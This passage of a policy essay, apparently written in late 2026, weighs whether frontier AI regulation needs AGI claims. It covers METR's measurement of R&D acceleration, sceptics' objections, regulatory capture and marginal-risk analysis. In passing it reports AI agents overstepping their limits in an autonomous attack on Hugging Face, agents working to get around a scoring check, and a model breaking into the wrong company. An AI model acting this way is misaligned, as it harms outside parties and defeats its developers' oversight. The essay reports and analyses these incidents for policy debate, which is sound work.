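Anthropic's early evidence that it was below the threshold was thin. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data, but nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that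 the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

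The public evidence is fairly sensitive to method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The philosopher Toby Ord also gets about 1.4, by treating part of the improvement as a one-off gain from a much larger training run. METR based its conclusion mostly on other evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says publishing the details would help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

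McCandlish may be right about that, but the redactions leave legislators relying on METR's judgment. Casper and colleagues had suggested giving the public a redacted document and the authorities the full one in such cases.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A document dated the day before had stated, with some uncertainty on Anthropic's part, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

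The filing is therefore partly a forecast, although Anthropic can measure the overall rate of progress. The company also had legal and commercial reasons to make the statement. A business about to sell shares can get into trouble for hiding a risk, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. METR's independent estimate makes the statement more credible. What follows from the statement is less clear. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications, so the condition had been met before the public knew much about the planned response.

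### Whether a forecast of acceleration is an AGI claim

A measurement of past acceleration is not a claim about AGI. METR compared scores on well-specified tasks and found that AI was mostly assisting researchers rather than doing research alone. A company could double its pace with this kind of assistance even if its models failed at many things people do easily.

Expectations about future progress matter more. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, a legislature that takes two years to pass a law will face four years' worth of progress, by the old standard, before the law takes effect. That is a good reason to start early and let officials update technical thresholds, and it holds for hacking or biology whether or not AGI ever arrives.

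Rodriguez describes a scenario in which the pace keeps increasing, so that the first two years' worth of progress takes 12 months, the next two years' worth takes six, then three, then six weeks. Developers would make eight years' worth of progress in 22.5 months, compared with less than four years' worth at a steady doubled pace. If the pattern continued, progress would become infinite after 24 months, so something would have to interrupt it. METR saw no significant bottleneck likely to do so within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it is not confident.

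The forecast that the pace will keep increasing doesn't mention AGI, but someone who accepts it will find it hard to deny that AGI is probably close. People who cite the forecast often draw that conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and expects the result to be disastrous. Rodriguez cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year.

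The forecast still has an advantage over a bare prediction of AGI, because people can test it without defining general intelligence. If Anthropic's pace is still about twice the old rate in late 2027, the people who predicted an explosion will have been wrong, at least about timing. But the measurements cover tasks with clear answers, so a rising score could exaggerate how fast AI is improving at messier work.

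Whether the case for a policy relies on claims about AGI therefore depends on whether it assumes that the pace of research will hold steady at double its earlier rate or keep rising. A requirement to report that pace to a regulator assumes neither, since the regulator would be collecting the evidence to choose between the two forecasts. Better protection against theft is easy to justify at a steady doubled pace, because a stolen model would put a rival further ahead than before. A cap on the computing power that companies give to AI-run research is harder to justify at that pace, because it would mostly delay useful products. Its supporters have to argue that the pace will keep rising and that the resulting systems would be dangerous.

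## Objections from people who doubt AGI

A case for regulation that leaves out AGI satisfies some people who doubt that AGI is coming. Others object that advocates have dropped only the word "AGI" and kept the language, priorities and remedies that went with it.

### The language of AI risk

Eryk Salvaggio objects to the language of the AGI debate in an October 2025 essay for Tech Policy Press. For a sceptic, he writes, attending a conference on the dangers of AGI is like attending a service of someone else's religion. He thinks most of the people there are well-meaning experts who, because not everyone shares their beliefs, use words that both sides can accept, such as "safety" and "responsibility". But he argues that people who thought AGI was inevitable developed this vocabulary, and that it still restricts what anyone can say. Someone who brings up the power of AI companies seems to be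 bringing politics into an engineering discussion.

Salvaggio contrasts this with the Chevrolet Corvair, a 1960s car whose safety problems led manufacturers to change how they built cars. Software companies tend to leave users to decide whether a product is safe enough, and he thinks AI policy now does the same. He also notes that people demand laws to stop AGI from controlling society but avoid asking whether AI companies might control it.

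He is also concerned about trust. When a model misleads someone, an observer can call it a faulty system, which makes people trust it less, or a "deceptive machine", which makes it sound like a powerful mind and so suits the company selling it.

After the Hugging Face attack, Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objected to a blog post in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described OpenAI's agents as a civilisation, wrote of their "death" and compared one to Alexander the Great. She argues that such writing distracts from OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs it had spotted months earlier. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), likewise blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

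Olson and Mitchell are right that a company can't excuse itself by calling its agents rogues. But people who look only at the testing conditions may miss a fault in the model. Anthropic at first explained its incidents much as Mitchell would, but withdrew that explanation after studying Mythos 5's behaviour more closely. Similarly, the Corvair's manufacturer was responsible for the car, but somebody still had to study how it handled bends. An investigator can write that agents "wanted" to learn how the scoring worked without attributing feelings to them, because the word helps to predict what they will do next, whereas a comparison with Alexander the Great does not.

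If Salvaggio is right, the slant should show up in legislation, and in places it does. California's SB 53 places its duties on the companies, so it doesn't hide them. But its single-incident definition of catastrophe leaves out harms that build up across many users, and its clause on deceptive models covers an incident only if the model itself deceived its developer. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested a notification duty that depends instead on what happened to the victim. Although the wording comes from an AI company, someone who finds talk of machine deception absurd could easily apply it. Legislators can therefore correct much of the slant by redrafting particular clauses.

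Better drafting would not satisfy critics such as Watters (2026), who in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* rejects even Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as a normal technology like electricity. She sees this as another story of inevitable progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied the automation of American industry after the Second World War. Noble argued that engineers presented themselves as neutral servants of progress while working to meet the wishes of the owners and government agencies they depended on. Watters concludes that people still have a choice about AI, whether its promoters predict doom or abundance.

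She is right that a law on testing models doesn't settle whether a school or hospital should use them at all. But that isn't a reason to oppose the law, because a town that keeps every chatbot out of its schools could still have its records stolen by someone else's AI agents.

### Are the systems brittle?

Salvaggio also calls AI fragile and "hopelessly stupid", and he attributes many of its apparent improvements to interface design and more plausible sentences. This was arguable in October 2025 but is now plainly out of date. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. A computer checked the proof, so persuasive prose can't explain the result. The Los Angeles Times column lists it among AI's "purported achievements", but the dispute it describes is about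 who deserves the credit.

The Hugging Face attack also counts against the claim that AI is hopelessly stupid. Platformer's July 2026 column *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of AI agents designing and carrying out an attack of this kind, which a hopelessly stupid system could not have done.

The word "brittle" has held up better if it means unreliable. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes a February 2026 entry on the gap between what agents are capable of and what they do reliably. An August entry reports early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The incidents of 2026 also show skill mixed with bad judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 had the skill to break into a company, but it was confused and broke into the wrong one. OpenAI's agents put enormous effort into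 getting around a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

Salvaggio's warning about misplaced trust therefore still applies, but for a different reason. He feared that talk of approaching superintelligence would lead people to rely on weak systems. They may now rely on strong systems that occasionally fail in strange ways, and it is harder to stay alert when the results are usually good. The Los Angeles Times column gives a terrible example from the Iran war, in which the American military bombed a primary school and killed as many as 180 people. According to the column, the military had relied on AI to identify the school as a target. However, the column doesn't show that anyone trusted the system because of talk about AGI. The head of U.S. Central Command praised AI tools for turning work that took hours or days into seconds, and speed seems enough to explain why officers wanted them.

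Several of Salvaggio's other points don't depend on what AI can do. However good their models are, companies choose the models' goals, can leave safety checks to customers, and can publish impressive claims without outside review. These problems matter more if the models are powerful. His advice to work out which harms are most likely is also sound, although in late 2026 hacking by AI agents would have to rank high among them.

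### Whose priorities

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects to AGI mainly because of its effect on priorities. It describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so vague and so important that people can use it to justify almost anything. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for example, has defended AI's energy use by arguing that AGI will help to fix the climate, an argument Salvaggio also criticises.

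According to AI Now, the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for enormous data centres. It also gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI people already live with, as though the race to AGI would continue whatever they did, and it turns engineers into authorities on subjects they know little about. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have had to fight facial recognition in schools. People who predict that AGI will transform all work make this harder, because they see workers only as people the change will affect and overlook what workers know about their own jobs.

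AI Now extends this criticism to people who warn of extinction, because their warnings also advertise how powerful the technology is and encourage a race with China. It cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, a $1 billion Reagan administration programme that was supposed to produce general advances in AI. Fear of Japanese competition helped win support for the programme, which failed to meet its goals. The example is a fair warning about grand promises but weak evidence about today's AI, which has already achieved much of what the programme could not.

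Much of this is a criticism of company sales pitches, and dropping AGI from the case for regulation partly answers it. The rest still applies, because a bill on frontier models concentrates on a few companies and the dangers their specialists worry about, even if its drafters avoid the term AGI. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article in Prospect, quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments how journalists decided that autumn who counted as an expert. According to the article, journalists believed industry insiders too readily and ignored the industry's critics or treated them as mere sceptics.

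Different rules require different expertise. A nurse can tell a legislator that staff on a night shift will stop checking an AI's suggestions, but not whether a model can break into a power grid. Security researchers, many of whom work outside the AI companies, are the right people to ask about frontier testing. AI Now's complaint becomes serious if legislators pass a law on power grids but never pass one on hospitals.

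AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) shows that someone can share much of this criticism and still accept the weak independence claim. The group, which campaigns on the effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but argues that AGI should not be the sole focus, because highly capable models already urgently need governance.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

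The distraction hypothesis is the claim that warnings about the future draw attention away from present harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if all this happens, the talk distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

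Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm about AI. Executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone discussed extinction, and in industries such as tobacco they usually played down risks. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk.

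Newsom's record shows that a politician can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction, but we can't tell from it what California would have done without that talk. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks that critics call a distraction.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis on individuals in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the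 style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

In the first and third experiments, people who read the existential headlines rated AI's ability to cause an existential disaster about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less concerned about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing them. In the third, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

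One result points the other way. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will usually seem true by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, the result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance. The fall in the second experiment was probably also due to chance, though a small effect remains possible.

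The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They can't show whether months of such coverage would, and they took place well before the wave of fear in September 2026. More importantly, survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but a committee can't spend the same month on two bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey of research, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes herself said only, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that attention to long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

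Events in 2026 offer some evidence about whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from other harms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to users in October, about a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had filled the news with such talk. Evidently the news did not distract them. But distraction is more plausible in Congress, which has so little time for legislation of any kind.

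Some advocates have worried that warnings of extinction don't hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for groups that want the public to engage with AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 people. They reported that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and wrote that talk of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. That view was reasonable in November 2025, but ten months later a resignation letter about extinction prompted politicians to rush to propose laws.

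### How far the same rules serve both purposes

Distraction would matter less if rules for future dangers also dealt with present ones. Tokson and colleagues argued in Lawfare in April 2024 that such rules often do. Red teaming, or adversarial testing, can reveal whether a model produces abusive text and, in the same sessions, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains. Government screening before release could likewise catch both kinds of problem. If makers of self-driving cars have to pay for the accidents their cars cause, they have a reason to test carefully in new surroundings, a habit that is useful for makers of any autonomous system. Legislators can also amend an existing law to deal with a new threat more easily than they can write a new one.

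Existing laws on catastrophic AI risk also help address present-day harms, but less than the argument suggests. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they test for catastrophic risk, so a company could comply without checking whether its model encourages eating disorders. The same testers could check for both, but only if legislators require companies to have them do so.

No frontier law would reach some present harms. Tokson and colleagues mention Amazon's recruitment program, which learned from past hiring to mark women down. Such a program needs far less computing power than a frontier model, and no test for biological weapons would reveal its bias. Tokson and colleagues accept that particular uses of AI need their own rules. Swoboda and colleagues add that priorities can conflict, because removing biased and toxic material from training data might help with present harms but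 do nothing about existential ones. Advocates of frontier regulation can fairly claim that it helps with some present harms, but it can't replace a law on hiring.

### Rules that companies like

Critics also suspect that large developers welcome regulation because they expect to shape it. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for cases where a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead head off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks.

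This seems at odds with *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which Casper and colleagues likened AI's defenders to the tobacco industry because they kept asking for more evidence. Some companies may warn about risk while others doubt it, and one company may do both at different times. But if critics can find a bad motive in either position, legislators can't use motive to judge which rules are bad.

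It is more useful to look at the rules companies propose. *Of course the government should regulate AI*, a Los Angeles Times column from autumn 2026, recalls that the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried asked Congress in 2022 to put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in charge of digital assets. That commission was underfunded and overworked, while the alternative, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was well funded and known to distrust cryptocurrency. The column argues that OpenAI's wish to make CAISI the main federal AI regulator poses a similar danger, since CAISI is part of a standards agency whose AI consortium includes nearly every AI company.

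The column's other example is the accord that leading AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026. They agreed to keep robust internal controls, set up internal teams to check that products work as intended, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee AI development. As the column describes it, the accord does not provide for government oversight, and President Trump praised it as "tremendous self-policing". In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the month. The deadline makes the promises easier to check, but the companies still hire the auditors.

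The suspicion is therefore justified for the accord. It is partly justified for OpenAI's blueprint, because CAISI could not block a release under that plan. It is less convincing against Amodei's proposal, which would let the government stop Anthropic from selling a model that failed its tests. Legislators can ask whether any proposal would let the regulator refuse permission, give it its own money and staff, and let it see a company's evidence without the company's consent. A company may still support such a rule in the hope of burdening smaller rivals, which is one reason for thresholds that exempt them.

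Leaving AGI out of the argument does nothing to prevent regulatory capture and could make it slightly worse. A regulator that has to measure a model's skill in hacking or biology needs access to the model and people who understand it, and AI companies have most of both. The column's solution is to enforce existing law, as Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, recommends. That would at least leave the matter to courts and agencies that AI companies did not design.

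### Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan on extraordinary measures

The journalist Derek Thompson took up the objection about remedies in May 2026, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology as one of the best things anyone had written on the subject, and he accepted that AI's economic effects so far looked normal. Growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he asked what would follow if the essay was wrong. He wrote that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.

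Thompson worried that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He concluded that AI is abnormal in this respect, and wrote that he could understand a plan to treat it as a technology requiring "extraordinary regulations" to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He did not specify those regulations.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied the same month in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agreed that economic effects and dangers are separate questions. The economy may be slow to absorb AI, but a criminal doesn't have to wait for businesses to reorganise. The harm criminals do depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Normal employment figures are therefore no evidence that AI is safe, and Thompson's views are consistent with each other.

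They disagreed about the remedy. They describe extraordinary intervention as a matter of degree, with three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that somebody expects and not harm that has happened. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure would deal with the risk.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
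- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, and the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary evaluation before release fairly low on this scale and treat licensing and limits on open-weight models as much more drastic. They don't discuss incident reporting in this essay, but the table extends their marks to it and to different versions of the other two measures.

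| Measure | Precautionary? | Restricts people not directly responsible? | Bypasses normal process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, by statute | Yes | Yes for misuse, no for harm by the developer's own agents | No |
| Compulsory testing with power to block, by statute | Yes, but blocks only models that fail | As for licensing, but less severely | No |
| Voluntary testing, by executive order | Slightly | Slightly | Partly |
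| Incident reporting, by statute | No | Hardly | No |

Licensing is precautionary because a developer needs permission before anyone has been harmed. Compulsory testing is also precautionary, but a failed test gives the regulator evidence about a particular model. Incident reporting doesn't restrict anyone's research or sales. A company may have to report a customer's crime, for which it isn't directly responsible, but this only takes some paperwork.

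The second mark fits some dangers much better than others. Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about misuse, where the criminal is directly responsible and the developer at most makes the crime easier. The Hugging Face attack two months later involved no outside criminal, and a rule about how OpenAI contains its agents would restrict the company that was responsible. By their standard, regulating agents is therefore easier to justify than regulating models that a terrorist might use.

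The third mark concerns how a government adopts a rule, not what it requires. Drug approval is highly precautionary, but few Americans consider it extraordinary, because Congress enacted it and companies can challenge decisions in court. An AI licensing law could have the same status. By contrast, the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 had all three marks, because they preceded any known harm from customers' use, applied to the developer and came from the executive branch alone.

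Kapoor and Narayanan had warned in May that such powers tend to grow. They challenged supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, asking whether they would ban open-weight models or restrict where researchers can travel. The June episode supports the warning in part, although the Commerce Department lifted the controls within weeks. The episode is a good reason to put limits in a statute, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to do by making suspension orders expire.

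Doubters also cite earlier attempts to restrict technology. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. Congress passed a narrower version that covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software, which online banking now depends on, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions. These cases show that frightened governments can restrict useful technology for little benefit, but not that they usually do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that people accepted greater police powers after terrorists began using dynamite.

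The skeptics' most relevant comparison is with programs that automatically search software for flaws. These programs have been far better than unaided people for years, anyone can download them, and defenders have benefited more than attackers. But they only find flaws, while the agents of July 2026 also used the flaws they found, without a person directing the attack. Defenders can use agents too, so the comparison may still hold in the long run, but it is less reassuring than it was in May.

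Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience rather than extraordinary measures, by helping hospitals, schools and power companies find and fix their weaknesses. They see it as an advantage that this imposes no costs on AI companies. Someone who accepts the comparison with a polluting factory will see that as a drawback. If Hugging Face has to pay for better defences against OpenAI's tests, OpenAI has less reason to run its tests carefully. Resilience is necessary against attackers whom regulators can't reach, but it is reasonable to make a developer that is subject to the law pay for its own precautions.

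The objection succeeds against licensing if the evidence for it concerns only what present models can do. It is much weaker against compulsory testing and barely applies to incident reporting. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably agree about reporting, since they recommended it in 2025 and still support transparency and auditing in their reply to Thompson.

Their preference for ordinary policymaking also rests on a forecast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He told Persuasion that his disagreement with others comes partly from claims that AI will transform the world in a year or two rather than over decades. If the pace of research that METR measured at Anthropic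 rose sharply, governments might not have time to strengthen every hospital and power company by ordinary means. That would weaken the case for relying on resilience, although restrictions on models would still have gaps for the reasons Kapoor and Narayanan give.

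## Objections from people who doubt new regulation is needed

Anyone who leaves AGI out of the argument has to treat frontier AI as one more powerful tool, and many laws already govern what people do with powerful tools. Fraud and hacking are crimes whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. Product liability law lets people sue the maker of a defective product that injures them, and consumer law forbids companies from misleading their customers. An opponent of new regulation can therefore accept that AI is dangerous and reject only the premise that existing law gives developers too little reason to prevent harm.

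### Rules on use instead of development

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues for use-based regulation, which restricts what people may do with an AI system, for example in hiring or lending, but leaves developers free to build it. The paper compares AI to a hammer. If someone uses a hammer to hurt a person, the law punishes the attacker, and there are no separate rules for making hammers. Similarly, American lawmakers held websites accountable for breaking the law but put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email.

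Regulating how AI is used, rather than how it is developed, is attractive because legislators don't have to define a frontier model, choose a compute threshold or predict what the next generation of models will be able to do. A law against fraud doesn't go out of date when someone finds a cheaper way to train a model. Perault adds that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to a rule on development, while startups can't. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has an interest in the argument, but compliance costs do usually weigh more on small firms.

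Some people who doubt new regulation is needed still see a role for government. Perault thinks prosecutors may need technical training, and a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that the Justice Department and other agencies determine how existing law applies to AI, look for gaps and recommend fixes.

The hammer comparison works best for a tool that does nothing until someone picks it up, but nobody aimed OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. A supporter of use-based rules could answer that OpenAI was using its own models when it tested them, so a rule on use would cover the attack. That is a fair answer, but it blurs the line between use and development, because testing is part of developing a model. Governments also regulate how companies make some products, including cars, drugs and explosives, so the history of regulation only partly supports Perault.

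### How to estimate marginal risk

People who prefer use-based rules often add that any new law should deal with a model's marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the danger from existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give a method for estimating it. They wrote it for open-weight models, but the steps work for any model:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
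2. Estimate the existing risk, without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Estimate how much risk the model adds, given those defences.
5. Work out how difficult and costly it would be to defend against the added risk.

A final step is to state the assumptions behind the answer, which often turn out to matter most.

Suppose criminals try to break into hospitals' computers 10,000 times a year, and existing defences stop 99% of the attempts, so 100 succeed. A new model doubles the number of attempts and helps the attackers enough that the defences stop only 98%. Now 400 succeed, so the marginal risk is 300 break-ins a year. If the hospitals then use the same model to repair their software and stop 99.5% of attempts, break-ins fall back to 100. That brings the marginal risk to zero, but at the hospitals' expense rather than the developer's.

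*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The investor Martin Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), as a new *class* of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. The 300 extra break-ins might not count under this definition, since criminals were already breaking into hospitals. People who agree that policy should focus on marginal risk may therefore disagree about whether a large increase in an existing crime qualifies.

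### A hacking case

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to software that finds security flaws automatically. The threat came from individual hackers, small groups and governments. The existing risk was considerable, because attackers had long used automated tools and need only one flaw that works. Defenders had layers of protection and paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk from open-weight models as low, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used them for this purpose, and defenders could use the same models. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

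The models have changed a lot since then. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave a group of large American companies early access for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares these companies with Chinese and Russian ones that Anthropic doesn't serve. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, moved much of their effort to other companies' software. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

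Mosk found no change in the *number* of flaws that attackers exploited. The share fell by more than half only because disclosures more than doubled, so that last result doesn't show a drop in attacks. The study is better evidence against the reasonable fear that publishing so many extra flaws would help attackers. It can't show whether users installed the repairs.

Opponents of regulation can cite Glasswing as evidence that the industry can strengthen defences without a new law. Anthropic also covered part of the cost by committing up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. But the result depended on defenders having better access, which they had in 2026 because one developer chose to hold back its model. Another developer might have released a similar model to everyone at once, and a law that regulated only use would not have prevented that.

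The method is also hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Kapoor and colleagues designed it for intentional misuse, so its first step is to identify a malicious person, and no such person was behind the attack. They acknowledge that the method can't account for risks nobody has thought of.

### A biological case

The threat here is a person with little training who wants to make and release a dangerous virus. The existing risk is hard to estimate because there have been so few attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to kill at random rarely have the expertise and resources to do it. Lack of information has not been the main obstacle. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* notes that genetic recipes are widely available and basic laboratory kits cost a few hundred dollars.

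Existing defences include intelligence agencies, disease surveillance and companies that check orders for synthetic DNA. The United States imposed new rules on such orders in 2026, according to a list of articles in Homeland Security Newswire. Dean Ball, who worked on the federal screening framework while at the White House, told Wiblin that people can get around screening but that several imperfect defences together can still work well.

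The evidence that AI adds risk is clearer in computer-based tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit in their laboratory trial. Many people took this to mean that novices lacked skills they could learn only by hand. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that frequent wrong advice was another reason. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates how much current models help novices. However, accurate advice does not guarantee that a novice can complete an experiment, and nobody has published a repeat of the trial with newer models.

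Defence against biological attack is expensive but also useful for other purposes. The British government has put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is partly meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, which would be worth paying for even if no terrorist ever used AI.

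The marginal risk could be small and still matter. Suppose the chance of an attack that kills 10 million people is one in 10,000 a year, and AI doubles it. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. Nobody could detect the increase by counting attacks, because even the doubled rate would average one attack every 5,000 years.

### Waiting until the risk is understood

Casado wants the government to depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI compared with earlier computer systems. When he wrote this in December 2024, he pointed out that people had once called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but that far more powerful models had since had little effect on security. He also noted that deepfakes had not visibly swung the American election. His point about security is now out of date. In January 2026, he and two colleagues still argued on a16z's podcast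 episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?* for regulating harmful uses until people understood the marginal risks better, but that year's hacking incidents were not yet known.

Casado's standard can be met. His example of a new class of risk is the internet worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. AI agents that break into a company without a human attacker seem at least as new as worms were.

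It is harder to say when people understand a risk well enough. The biological example shows that the record of attacks may never settle the question, so legislators would have to rely on studies of what models add beyond existing tools, and few exist. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found that six left out part of the analysis. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. Requiring developers to make that comparison would help meet Casado's standard, but he would presumably regard the requirement as a new rule that has to wait.

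The baseline can also move. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect when developers compare each model with what is already on the market. If every release adds 10% to the risk of the previous one, each looks acceptable, but after eight releases the risk has more than doubled. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a worse case, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A law could avoid both problems by fixing the baseline, for instance as the tools available on a particular date.

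Someone can also think the marginal risk is low and still want oversight. A July 2026 article in Persuasion dismisses fears of superintelligence and calls the danger of engineered viruses "hardly unique to AI", but still recommends having independent experts who can test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

### Whether governments can control development

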